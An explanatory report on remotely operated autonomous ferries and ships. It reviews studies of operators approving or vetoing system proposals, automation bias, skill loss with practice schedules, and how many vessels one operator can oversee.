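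If a vessel carries passengers, somebody has to be able to reach a person in the water or put out a fire within a few minutes. A backup operator ashore cannot do this, even with a longer deadline for taking over control. The owner can keep a crew member on board or fit equipment that passengers can use by themselves. On a short city route, the owner can also rely partly on the nearby shore. The operator of the *Estelle* thought landing passengers was always quicker and safer than launching a lifeboat, but this only works if the ferry can still reach a quay.

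## Do operators judge the system's proposals or merely accept them?

Participants in the Trondheim experiment learned from the takeover message that something was wrong. A request for approval suggests that nothing is wrong, because the system proposes only manoeuvres that its calculations favour. Requiring approval protects the vessel only if operators refuse bad proposals. It can do harm if they also refuse good ones and then steer worse than the system would have.

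### Seven navigators and 56 decisions

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) reports the closest maritime test. Seven deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, took part in a full bridge simulator. They were asked to imagine that they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships and unable to follow any of them closely. When a ship met a difficult situation, the system raised a red flag and the student went to that ship's bridge, where a chart showed the system's proposed route. The student could veto the proposal by taking over within one to two minutes; otherwise the ship began the manoeuvre.

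Each navigator faced the same eight scenarios, based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord, for a total of 56 runs. In four scenarios, the system's proposal was poor enough that the navigator should have intervened, although following it would not have caused a collision. In the other four, the navigator should not have intervened.

The navigators did well in simple traffic and much worse in complex traffic. Over all the runs, they accepted as many poor proposals as they overrode good ones. One navigator took over in seven of the eight scenarios, overriding all four poor proposals and three good ones. Another intervened only twice. In one scenario, five of the seven navigators overrode a good proposal. At most one of those five overrides came from the navigator who took over seven times, so the group overrode good proposals in at least seven of the 28 runs that had them. They therefore accepted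 poor proposals in at least seven of the other 28 runs, or at least a quarter.

Two of the five overrides in that scenario put the ship dangerously close to another vessel. The navigators responsible did not notice, and said in interviews afterwards that they thought they had handled the situation well.

Several navigators took over needlessly because they liked the proposed manoeuvre and wanted to start it at once. The system gave them no way to tell it to start immediately, so their approval looked like a refusal. A button for this would be an easy improvement.

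The navigators were also poor judges of their own understanding. How well they thought they understood the system's reasoning was not clearly related to how often they made the right decision. Two of the seven told Madsen and colleagues that none of the suggestions had been misleading. An owner therefore cannot rely on operators' own accounts to find out whether they are checking proposals.

A test of seven students new to the system cannot give a reliable error rate for experienced operators. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, and half the proposals were poor, far more than anyone would accept on a working ship. The difficulty probably made the students do worse than they would on an ordinary voyage, but the poor proposals may have made them do better by soon giving them reason to be suspicious.

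### Consent compared with veto

The most direct comparison of the arrangements used simulated drones. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had participants control one, two or four of them by hand, by consent or by veto, which drone researchers call "management by exception". Some participants had a decision aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 95% of the time. Participants performed clearly better under consent than under manual control or veto. Their ratings of their workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the accuracy of the aid.

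Operators who each directed four simulated armed drones did best on several measures when they had a veto, but they also destroyed friendly targets more often. Cummings and Mitchell likewise found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's proposal without checking it against other evidence, in drone operators who had only a veto. This makes sense because an operator with a veto accepts a proposal by doing nothing.

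A veto also makes the operator decide when to step in. Early in an encounter, the operator has time to act but little sign that the system is wrong, and by the time the mistake is obvious, it may be too late to correct it. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, who would face it if aircraft chose more of their own routes.

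Consent avoids some of these problems, but it does not ensure that the operator has understood the proposal. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained goals that could not both be met, and in others the instruction was sound but the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The automation could not act until the pilots consented, so they could have stopped it every time.

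They often missed the conflict, particularly when short of time. They were worst at noticing errors in how the automation would carry out an instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. At sea, a system might similarly propose turning to starboard for a crossing ferry, then cutting a corner over a shallow patch to rejoin the route. The operator expects the turn, finds it on the chart and approves the plan without looking at the corner.

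Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Time pressure made matters worse, as did some forms of trust and distrust. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this work, reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, and so did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising because distrustful pilots might be expected to check more carefully. It suggests that telling operators to be suspicious is not enough if they do not know what to look for.

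Consent therefore seems to work best when the operator already has a fairly exact idea of what the system should do, as a ferry operator does when approving the same docking for the hundredth time. It seems to work less well when an operator arrives in the middle of an encounter between four ships and has no such idea.

### How a bad proposal gets through

Automation bias can be strong even when contrary evidence is visible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which student volunteers did cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. When the computer gave intentionally wrong prompts, the students made errors about 65% of the time, although the flight instruments contradicted the prompts. Trained officers would probably do better, but they may not have instruments that are independent of the computer, as the students did.

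An operator ashore may not be able to judge the system's proposals independently. Lynch (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators depend more on the technology than they would on board. If the radar picture on the operator's desk comes through the same software that produced the proposal, a ship that the software has missed will be absent from both, so the operator can compare them carefully and still find nothing wrong. A raw radar image or an unprocessed camera view is a better check than another display built on the system's own list of ships.

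Lynch identifies seven connected factors in decisions that people and machines make together: decision support, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of roles, accountability and situation awareness. Most experiments on approval vary only one or two of these, usually transparency. They leave out, for example, what happens when a colleague has already agreed with the proposal.

A proposal can also keep operators from considering alternatives. Someone who sees a proposed route as a dotted line on the chart tends to ask whether it is acceptable, which is easier than deciding what the ship should do. Cummings and Mitchell saw a related effect in drone operators who received explicit recommendations and could negotiate for later arrival times. The operators fixated on finding the best possible schedule when they should have been attending to other things.

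Pooled results from 18 experiments in several fields fit this explanation. The more of a task the automation did, the better people performed while it worked (correlation +0.51), but the worse they performed when it failed and they had to continue by hand (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, when the automation recommended or chose an action rather than only describing the situation. People who choose an action themselves apparently stay more aware of what is going on.

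When the system requests approval, it has already chosen a manoeuvre, so the operator can accept it without judging it. Where there is time, the system could instead describe the encounter, ask the operator to choose a manoeuvre, and compare that choice with its own plan.

The pooled results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, and it measures how people coped with a breakdown, not how well they spotted a bad proposal. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

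Bad proposals are also likely to be rare. An operator who answers 20 requests a shift and works 15 shifts a month sees 300. If one proposal in 100 is bad, the operator meets three a month on average. If one in 1,000 is bad, it takes more than three months on average to meet one, and by then the operator has approved about a thousand good ones. None of the maritime experiments has reproduced such a long run of good proposals. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff, 2026), several of the 66 maritime professionals and students surveyed were worried about its effect. One feared that with such an assistant the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

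### Refusing good advice

Operators can also err by rejecting good advice. This error gets less attention, although it may be just as common. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid that advised them which way to turn. The aid was right 87% of the time, but the students followed it only 71% of the time. For every 100 pieces of advice, they rejected 29, of which at most 13 were wrong. They therefore rejected at least 16 of the 87 correct pieces, or nearly a fifth.

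The ships passed each other more than twice as far apart when the students followed the aid as when they did not. The students had learned that a ship giving way should turn right and pass behind the other. They followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left, even though the recommended turn was safer in most of those cases. They were judging the advice by a rule of thumb that was less accurate than the aid.

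Experts also refuse advice that does not match their own approach. Westin (2017) notes in *Strategic Conformance* that air traffic controllers may reject a system's solution because it solves the problem differently than they would, whether or not they can see the reasoning behind it. A navigator who prefers to turn early may refuse a sound proposal to turn late.

### A thousand proposals

Suppose the system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, and the operator refuses 60% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. The operator then stops six bad proposals and lets four through, but also refuses about 20 of the 990 good ones. Only six of the roughly 26 refusals, or 23%, are justified.

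Approval cuts the number of the system's bad manoeuvres that are carried out from ten to four, but the operator has to replace each of the 26 refused manoeuvres, and some of the replacements will be bad too. If a quarter of them are, they add six or seven bad manoeuvres, and the total is slightly higher than the ten there would have been without approval.

More generally, let *b* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of those that the operator catches, and *w* the share of good proposals that the operator wrongly refuses. Let *r* be the share of the operator's replacement manoeuvres that are bad. Approval reduces the number of bad manoeuvres if

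r < (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × w)

The right-hand side is simply the share of refusals that are justified. With the same operator and systems of different quality, it changes a great deal:

| Bad proposals per 1,000 | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals refused | Justified share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |

Almost any competent operator makes the ship safer when the system is mediocre. But if the system is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, requiring approval does more harm than good unless fewer than 3% of the operator's own manoeuvres are bad. As the system improves, approval becomes harder to justify unless operators also refuse fewer good proposals.

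The evidence suggests that the figures of 60% and 2% are fairly favourable to the operator. The navigators in the fjord caught at most 75% of the poor proposals when half of all proposals were poor, and they overrode at least a quarter of the good ones. In the scenario with five needless overrides, two led to a close encounter, which would make *r* 40%. That figure comes from a handful of runs in one of the hardest scenarios, so it may not be typical.

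Counting bad manoeuvres also treats them all as equally serious. If the six that the operator stops would have been collisions, and the operator's own mistakes only bring ships slightly too close, approval is worthwhile even when it increases the total number of bad manoeuvres. An owner would need to know which kinds of error operators catch, but the fjord runs included no proposals that would have led to a collision.

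### Do reasons help?

The usual remedy is to show operators why the system has chosen a manoeuvre. The navigators in the fjord rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 out of 100 on average, and all of them asked for a way to fast-forward the encounter to see how it would turn out.

In one scenario, two ships were approaching from starboard, and the system proposed passing behind the first and then turning to port to leave more room for the second. The navigators thought the ship would turn to port and cross ahead of both. They were therefore judging a manoeuvre the system had not proposed, although its actual proposal was still not the best available. A fast-forward function would have corrected the misunderstanding in seconds.

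Written reasons are harder to get right. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that explains a proposal by comparing it with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down. The planner scores each possible route by adding up seven penalties, for such things as collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and departures from the planned course, and proposes the route with the lowest total. The software finds the penalty on which the proposal beats the alternative by the widest margin and presents that as the reason.

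Suppose the proposal scores 2 for collision risk and 5 for leaving the planned course, while the alternative scores 6 and 2. Lower scores are better, so the system chooses the proposal, with a total of 7 against 8. The display shows that the proposal keeps a greater distance from the other ship, but not that the alternative stays closer to the planned course. This is a sensible way to explain the system's choice, but it gives the operator only the case in favour. An operator deciding whether to refuse would also want to see the strongest point against the proposal, which the software could find by the same method.

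Jose and colleagues tried the display on four experienced officers, who each accepted or declined four proposals. All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two trials. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three declined. They wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs, whereas the students in the earlier experiment had stuck to a collision rule. Explaining the planner's costs could not have resolved the officers' objection, because the planner had no way to communicate with the other ships.

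The fourth officer accepted the same proposal and said the alternative had helped. Nobody established which decision was better, and the officers could pause and rewind the video, so the trial provides little evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors in real time. The officers liked the explanations but found they added to the workload. One ignored them in a simple encounter because the route on the chart was clear enough. Jose and colleagues suggest that the display should offer explanations when the operator asks.

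Larger experiments have given mixed results. Pharmer and colleagues had 72 psychology students steer through 32 encounters that required a turn, with an aid that was wrong in four of them. The students learned beforehand that the aid weighed passing distance, efficiency and the collision rules. They followed its advice more often than the students in the earlier experiment, and their ships passed at safer distances. But the earlier aid ignored the collision rules, so the students may have followed the new one more because it agreed with what they had been taught. Following advice more often also doesn't show that the students were better at refusing it when it was wrong.

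In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed the aid's confidence in each recommendation, and this did not help. This is discouraging for displays like Porathe's, which shows an unexplained "98". But Cummings and Mitchell found that operators treated all probabilities alike when nothing on the screen showed uncertainty visually. A drawing of where the other ship might be in five minutes may help the operator more than a percentage, though neither experiment compared the two.

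More information can also make operators less active, and the information they like is evidently not the same as the information that helps them refuse bad proposals. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, added layers of information about the system's decisions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next. But the added layers did not improve every part of their situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

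The survey by Jirak and colleagues gives little evidence that mariners resist this passivity. Respondents first said how they would handle an encounter and then saw the assistant's decision with an explanation. Most said that it had not changed what they intended to do, but the assistant was always right and the respondents had mostly chosen correctly already, so they had little reason to change their minds. The order of the questions is still worth copying, because an operator who has to choose a manoeuvre before seeing the system's cannot simply accept it, although many encounters do not allow time for this.

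### Alternatives, fewer requests and planted errors

Offering several manoeuvres instead of one might keep operators from considering only the first. Two of the navigators in the fjord asked for this, and three of the four officers in the trial by Jose and colleagues wanted to choose the alternative themselves. There is little evidence that it improves decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that, in a laboratory control task, performance was significantly worse when people and a computer drew up options together than when either did so alone. A short list prepared by the system involves less sharing of the task, but operators still need longer to compare three routes than to judge one.

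Asking the operator only about consequential choices looks more promising in theory. Suppose the system can pick out the 100 most difficult of its 1,000 proposals, and these include eight of the ten bad ones. The same operator then stops about five bad proposals instead of six, but refuses only about two good ones instead of 20. Asking about 100 proposals is safer than asking about all 1,000 if more than about 6% of the operator's own manoeuvres are bad.

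This remedy has two difficulties. The system has to identify the doubtful proposals, but its confidence may be just as high when it has mistaken the tug and barge for separate vessels. The remaining requests are also the ones operators handle worst. The navigators in the fjord did well in simple traffic, where their approval was hardly needed, and made most of their mistakes in complex traffic. An operator who wrongly refuses a quarter of the good proposals among the difficult 100 would be back to more than 20 needless refusals. The remedy depends on operators using the time they save to examine the difficult cases better, and nobody has tested whether they do.

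Finally, the centre could have the system occasionally display a deliberately bad proposal, which the ship would never carry out, and record whether the operator refused it. Adding 20 of these to the 1,000 proposals would raise the share of bad ones from 1% to about 3%, giving the operator more reason to keep looking. The owner could also replace the assumed 60% with a measured rate. That rate would be rough, because an operator who caught 12 of the 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The centre would have to combine results from several months or several operators.

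Some evidence suggests that people who encounter an aid's failures during training use it differently afterwards, but none of the 18 pooled experiments included such training. Planting errors during live operation carries risks. Under a veto arrangement, a software fault could make the vessel carry out a planted proposal. An operator busy refusing a planted proposal may miss a real one. And if low trust in automation is associated with missed conflicts, as Olson found, too many planted errors could make operators worse at the job. A simulator at the same desk avoids the first two problems, although operators there know they are being tested.

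## Do operators lose their skills, and does regular manual control preserve them?

An operator who refuses a bad proposal has to find a better manoeuvre and may have to steer it by hand. Critics of the backup role say that people who spend years watching a reliable system lose the ability to do this. The three abilities at risk do not necessarily fade together. Handling is making the vessel go where the operator wants, such as stopping it beside a quay in a crosswind. Judgement is knowing where the vessel is, what should happen next and, when something looks odd, what has failed. Monitoring is noticing the automation's mistakes while the automation is still in control.

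Aalberg and Kongsvik (2026) analysed what 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships had written about the safety of automation and sorted it into 12 themes, which Norwegian SciTech News lists with sample comments in *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*. Some themes concern the equipment: whether it is reliable and easy to use, has backups, can cope with bad weather and can be overridden by people. Others concern how many crew stay on board, who does the maintenance and who evacuates the passengers. Another theme is the seafarers' own competence and awareness. Aalberg had not expected so many of them to worry most about losing their skills and growing mentally "lazy" from "just sitting there".

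Skill loss is best treated as one prominent worry among several, because "many" is not a proportion and a large share of the answers concerned the technology. The comments also describe different losses. One officer complained about monitoring: "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". Another expected less engaged crews to know less about navigation, which is closer to judgement. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, a set of slides that also covers the fieldwork on automated car ferries, includes a concern about handling. A crew member there thought automatic docking might do the job as well as the crew, but that a crew with no practice in docking by hand would lack "the feeling" for it when the system failed.

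### What the officers' answers can show

Officers can reliably report how often they steer and how closely they follow the system, but they are less able to tell whether they have become worse at something they no longer do. Many were also making predictions, because the survey asked about future ships. On a scale from 1 to 5, bridge officers gave the automation already on board an average trust score of 4.08, while statements such as "autonomous vessels will make seafaring safer" scored 2.19 among all the seafarers surveyed.

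The officers who commented may not be typical either, because worried officers may have been more willing to write something. In Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), the 1,009 who commented were about half of the 2,016 bridge officers surveyed. Trust in autonomy was also 21% lower for each extra point of commitment to the profession, again on a five-point scale. Committed officers' pride in their work may help them see dangers that others miss, or it may lead them to overrate the skills that automation threatens. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

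The answers are a reason to measure skill loss and can help researchers decide what to measure. They are consistent with the accounts of the five ferry navigators that led Veitch and colleagues to warn of deskilling, but neither the respondents nor the navigators took a skills test.

### Sixteen airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is the climb away after abandoning a landing. In one condition the pilots flew by hand but kept the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In another they flew using only the basic instruments.

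The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% when flying by hand without it. These differences could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they still practised, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so most had kept the skill despite little recent practice. The missed approach, when a lot happens at once, was harder. Pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

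The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally follows the route for them and shows the aircraft's position on a map. All 16 said they had practised this a great deal in early training, but none still practised it to maintain the skill. Fifteen made at least one significant error.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who got it wrong |
|---|---|
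| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Keeping track of the flight in this way is "flat-out intellectual work", Casner told Inside Science. A ferry operator with the same weakness might stop the vessel neatly with the joystick but lose track of which side of a shoal it was on.

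The pilots had similar trouble with faulty instruments. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify such faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the altimeter with the cockpit's other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

In the last test, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, much as ice had on Air France flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half had the problem under control after no more than two warnings, while the rest set off between 4 and 13. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

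### Whether the pilots had really lost anything

Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so Casner and colleagues inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' statements that their early training had been thorough. Some may never have been very good at navigating by beacon.

An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, fills part of this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations had declined significantly. Both studies found that judgement suffers more than handling, and because they have different weaknesses, their agreement makes the finding fairly solid for pilots.

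US rules follow the same pattern. Pilots who have not flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but they may not fly on instruments after more than six months of inactivity.

Casner and colleagues also tried to find out why some pilots did worse than others. About every two minutes, they asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task, about the flight more generally or about something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The study found no connection between mind-wandering and errors in hand-flying.

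Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to follow it unaided. If so, operators could protect their judgement by paying attention, even if they never touched the controls. But some people may be less attentive than others, with or without automation, and this would produce the same correlations.

Operators ashore could lose their handling skills faster than the pilots did. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average, including roughly 4,800 in aircraft without a flight management computer, where they did the navigation themselves. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less basic training. A remote operator who has had a few weeks at a joystick has far less manual experience than these pilots had.

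New operators may also have nobody to learn from. Torgeir Kolstø Haavik and colleagues interviewed 14 seafarers about changes in their profession. In Norwegian SciTech News' *New technology may weaken seafarers' professional judgment*, Haavik says people learn much of the practical work on board by working with experienced seafarers. New operators cannot learn this way in a control room where nobody regularly steers, even if the first recruits keep their skills.

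### Does practice prevent the loss?

The case for scheduled manual control depends on evidence that practice preserves skills, as well as evidence that skills fade. Casner and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence that practice helps. Pilots who practised flying by hand did not perform detectably better during the arrival and approach than pilots who didn't practise. However, the pilots counted as practising were the 11 of 16 who said they flew with the autopilot off "at least sometimes", which could mean weekly or once a year. Comparing them with the other five could reveal only a very large benefit.

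Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) studied more directly how airline pilots' handling relates to their recent flying. Casner and colleagues cite their work for the same mild deterioration, which they call "rustiness" and which led few pilots into significant errors. For a well-trained ferry operator, this favours the lighter of the schedules discussed earlier, with a manual crossing every few weeks, over one on every shift. The estimate is rough because docking a ferry with a joystick is a different task from flying an approach.

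Practice at diagnosing faults did not help the pilots either. Seven of the 16 said their airlines at least sometimes trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues think the airlines may rehearse a few familiar faults, so pilots learn those faults rather than a general way to investigate. A ferry operator who rehearses the same thruster failure every three months could be equally unprepared for a frozen camera picture or a wrong position reading.

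Practice also has to include the skills that fade. Casner and colleagues doubt that pilots keep their skill at reading the instruments by following the flight director. The same problem would arise on a ferry if the operator steered by joystick along a track drawn by the system, because the operator would practise steering but not navigation. For at least some practice crossings, the centre should hide the planned track and have the operator work out the route, the turning points and when to slow down.

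Operators can do much of this practice without a vessel. Casner and colleagues point to good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain the mental skills of flying. If this is also true at sea, operators could sit at an ordinary desk with a chart and recorded traffic and practise the skills that fade fastest, without adding risk for passengers. The owner could then reserve live manual crossings for practising vessel handling.

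### Ten minutes without the engine monitor

Apart from any effect on handling skills, manual work may also make people better at supervising the automation afterwards. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a simplified flight simulator. For three half-hour sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participants were supposed to catch.

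In the middle of the second session, Parasuraman and colleagues had one group do the engine task manually for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly got this manual period. Everyone else kept the automation throughout. During the first 40 minutes, all the groups missed most of the automation's failures. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more.

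The team had described an experiment with the same design three years earlier, in a conference paper that Morrison (1993) reprinted in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the failures before the manual period and about 62% after it. In a related experiment, people who watched the engine without any automation caught more than 75% of the malfunctions. Ten minutes of manual work therefore made up roughly two-thirds of the difference between monitoring with automation and monitoring without it. Experienced pilots, who started from a higher level, also improved after a manual period.

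This is encouraging for scheduled manual control, but the participants did the tracking task by hand the whole time, and this had not kept them alert to engine failures. They improved after doing the task that the automation normally did. If the same holds on a ferry, an operator who steers by hand for ten minutes won't necessarily get better at noticing boats that the system has missed. The closest equivalent to the engine task is keeping a lookout without the system's list of detected vessels.

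The manual period may have led to the improvement by reminding participants what a malfunction looked like, relieving their boredom, or showing them that malfunctions were common. The last explanation would not carry over well to a real control room. The laboratory automation failed often enough for the researchers to plot detection rates for every ten minutes, whereas an operator ashore may wait months to see a failure.

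A later experiment by Avril, Cegarra and colleagues (2021) helps a little, because it included automation that never failed. Participants did three tasks for 90 minutes, one of them automated. When the automation never failed, they spent less and less time looking at it. Planned periods of manual control greatly reduced this decline. Without those periods, participants also looked at the automated task less as their trust in it grew. People have to look at a display to spot a fault on it, but they may still fail to recognise the fault when they look.

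### How often would operators have to do it?

The benefit that Parasuraman's team found wore off, but they could sustain it with a second manual period that began half an hour after the first. At that rate, an operator on a ten-hour shift would have 20 ten-minute manual periods and spend a third of the shift without the automation. Two manual crossings a shift, as on the *Korsvika*, would leave hours in between for attention to drift. Manual periods more than half an hour apart might also work, since the team did not look for the longest effective interval.

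Steering by hand a third of the time would be hard to justify as a way to keep operators alert. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of the risks of practice, it would have to prevent every accident caused by a botched takeover just to offset the risk it adds.

A lookout exercise would avoid most of this risk. The ferry would continue to steer itself and avoid other boats, but for ten minutes the operator's screen would hide the system's list of detected vessels. The operator would mark every boat they found on the camera and radar pictures, and the software would compare the two lists. The operator would learn which boats they had missed, and any boat that only they had found might reveal a fault in the system. The system's warnings would have to stay on so that the operator would still be alerted to an emergency.

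Frequent switching between manual and automatic control can itself worsen performance. In a trial in the Navy report, a tracking task switched between the two 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes, and participants did worse the more often it switched. These results are preliminary, and the switching was much more frequent than twice an hour. The decline also seemed smaller when participants controlled the switching themselves, which is a reason to let operators choose when to begin an exercise.

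### What approval exercises

Approving proposals gives operators no practice in handling the vessel, but supporters of approval could argue that it protects judgement. They could cite the pilots whose minds wandered less and who navigated better, since a request for approval every few minutes is one way to return an operator's attention to the voyage.

But airline pilots already had a similar duty to check the computer. When the flight management computer calculates a new point at which to start the descent, standard procedure is for the crew to check it with their own rough calculation. When the computer takes up a new course, they are supposed to consult a chart. Fifteen of Casner's 16 pilots still made errors once the computer was off. Perhaps they had not been checking carefully, or perhaps checking the computer's answers is poor practice for working them out unaided. Either way, a requirement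 to check does not seem to be enough to preserve judgement.

Operators get better practice if they choose a manoeuvre before seeing the system's proposal, because they have to identify the other ships, apply the rules and decide on a turn without help. The centre could ask them to do this for a few requests on each shift, when there is plenty of time before the response deadline.

Approving the system's intentions gives operators little practice in diagnosing faults, because most requests arrive while the system is working properly and operators seldom have to work out which sensor is wrong. Some may not know the system well enough to do so. One ferry captain told Aalberg and colleagues that the shipping company paid too little attention to "system understanding", and that those present during development and testing had learned more than the rest. Fault practice for crews who lack this understanding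 should begin with teaching them how the system works.

| Skill | How quickly it seems to fade | Most promising practice | Does approval exercise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling | Slowly, if the operator learned it well | Occasional steering by hand with the same controls | No |
| Keeping track of the voyage and choosing manoeuvres | Within months | Navigating without the system's planned track, partly in a simulator | Partly, if the operator decides before seeing the proposal |
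| Diagnosing faults | Probably within months | Varied failures in a simulator, without warning | Very little |
| Noticing the system's mistakes | Within about 20 minutes of monitoring | Short, frequent periods of doing the system's task unaided | Perhaps, if the operator checks each proposal against raw radar or camera pictures |

These entries come mainly from studies of pilots and laboratory volunteers. The first three rows describe skills that people lose over time, while the last describes attention, which lapses during a shift and can recover in ten minutes. An owner who schedules one manual crossing a month may preserve the first skill but do almost nothing for the other two skills or for attention.

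### The missing measurements at sea

None of the maritime studies described so far followed operators for months to compare those who practised with those who did not. The Trondheim experiment compared navigators with gamers, all freshly trained, and the study of simulated fjord encounters tested students.

A planned study listed by CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, will examine monitoring more directly. Participants will first navigate by hand in a bridge simulator, then oversee an autonomous passage in which the system makes a deliberately flawed decision. The researchers will compare maritime officers with technically trained people from outside the industry and train some participants in how far to trust the system. The study should show who notices the flaw, but not how a year of monitoring affects either group.

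Car ferries would suit a longer trial because they repeat the same crossing thousands of times and some crews already steer by hand regularly. The owner could test all the operators at the start and assign them different amounts of practice. Researchers could test them again after three, six and twelve months on docking, navigating without the planned track, and handling faults they had not met before. Eight operators, the number on the example roster, would be too few, so several ferry companies would have to pool their results.

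The trial should also separate the effects of automation from those of ordinary absence, since an operator may be rusty after six weeks of only monitoring as well as after six weeks' holiday. If operators who only monitored dock as well as those who practised every week, the owner can cut back on manual crossings. If they dock no better than those returning from holiday, hours on watch should not count as practice.

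## How many vessels can one operator handle under each arrangement?

One participant in a study by Man and Persson (2026), *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, described a business model that relied largely on cutting crew costs, which make up an estimated 50–60% of operating costs on short routes. Moving operators ashore saves little of that unless each one looks after several vessels. How many an operator can manage depends on how often the vessels need attention, how long each request takes, and whether a second vessel can wait.

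### Ten minutes per ship

The best-known figure is MUNIN's six ocean-going ships per operator. *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022) explains that the operator would spend ten minutes of every hour virtually on board each ship, checking its key readings, so six ships would fill the hour. A centre for about 100 ships would have three control rooms, each with six operators and a supervisor. Operators would take fewer ships as traffic increased.

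*Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) lists, as design assumptions, five operators, a relief operator, a supervisor, an engineer and a captain for every 30 ships. That makes nine people on duty, or 3.3 ships per person. The figure did not apply to busy waters, because MUNIN envisaged unmanned operation only on the deep-sea part of the voyage, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

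Visiting six ships every hour leaves an operator no time for anything else, so answering a call means shortening or skipping a visit. Porathe jokes that today he would say five ships and ten minutes for coffee, but he thinks the number has to change with the traffic, the weather, the condition of the ships and the operator's expertise and workload.

*Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes the project's May 2015 test of the hypothesis that one operator can monitor six ships. Participants monitored six simulated ships and dealt with alarms on more than one at a time, with radio calls as a distraction. They generally performed well and found sensible ways to decide what to do first, but simultaneous events demanded more of their attention. MacKinnon and colleagues called the result for two events at once "inconclusive due to limited data analysis", though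 they wrote in their summary that the tests gave no reason to reject the hypothesis. This is weak support for the hypothesis because the trial was small.

### Quiet screens and a second crew

Newer designs do not require the hourly visits. SEAMLESS, an EU-funded project, is developing automated freight services for coastal and inland waters. The project's *Towards the Realisation of Maritime Logistics Redesign through Automation* (2026) lists a "low-attention" remote operation centre among the technologies it needs.

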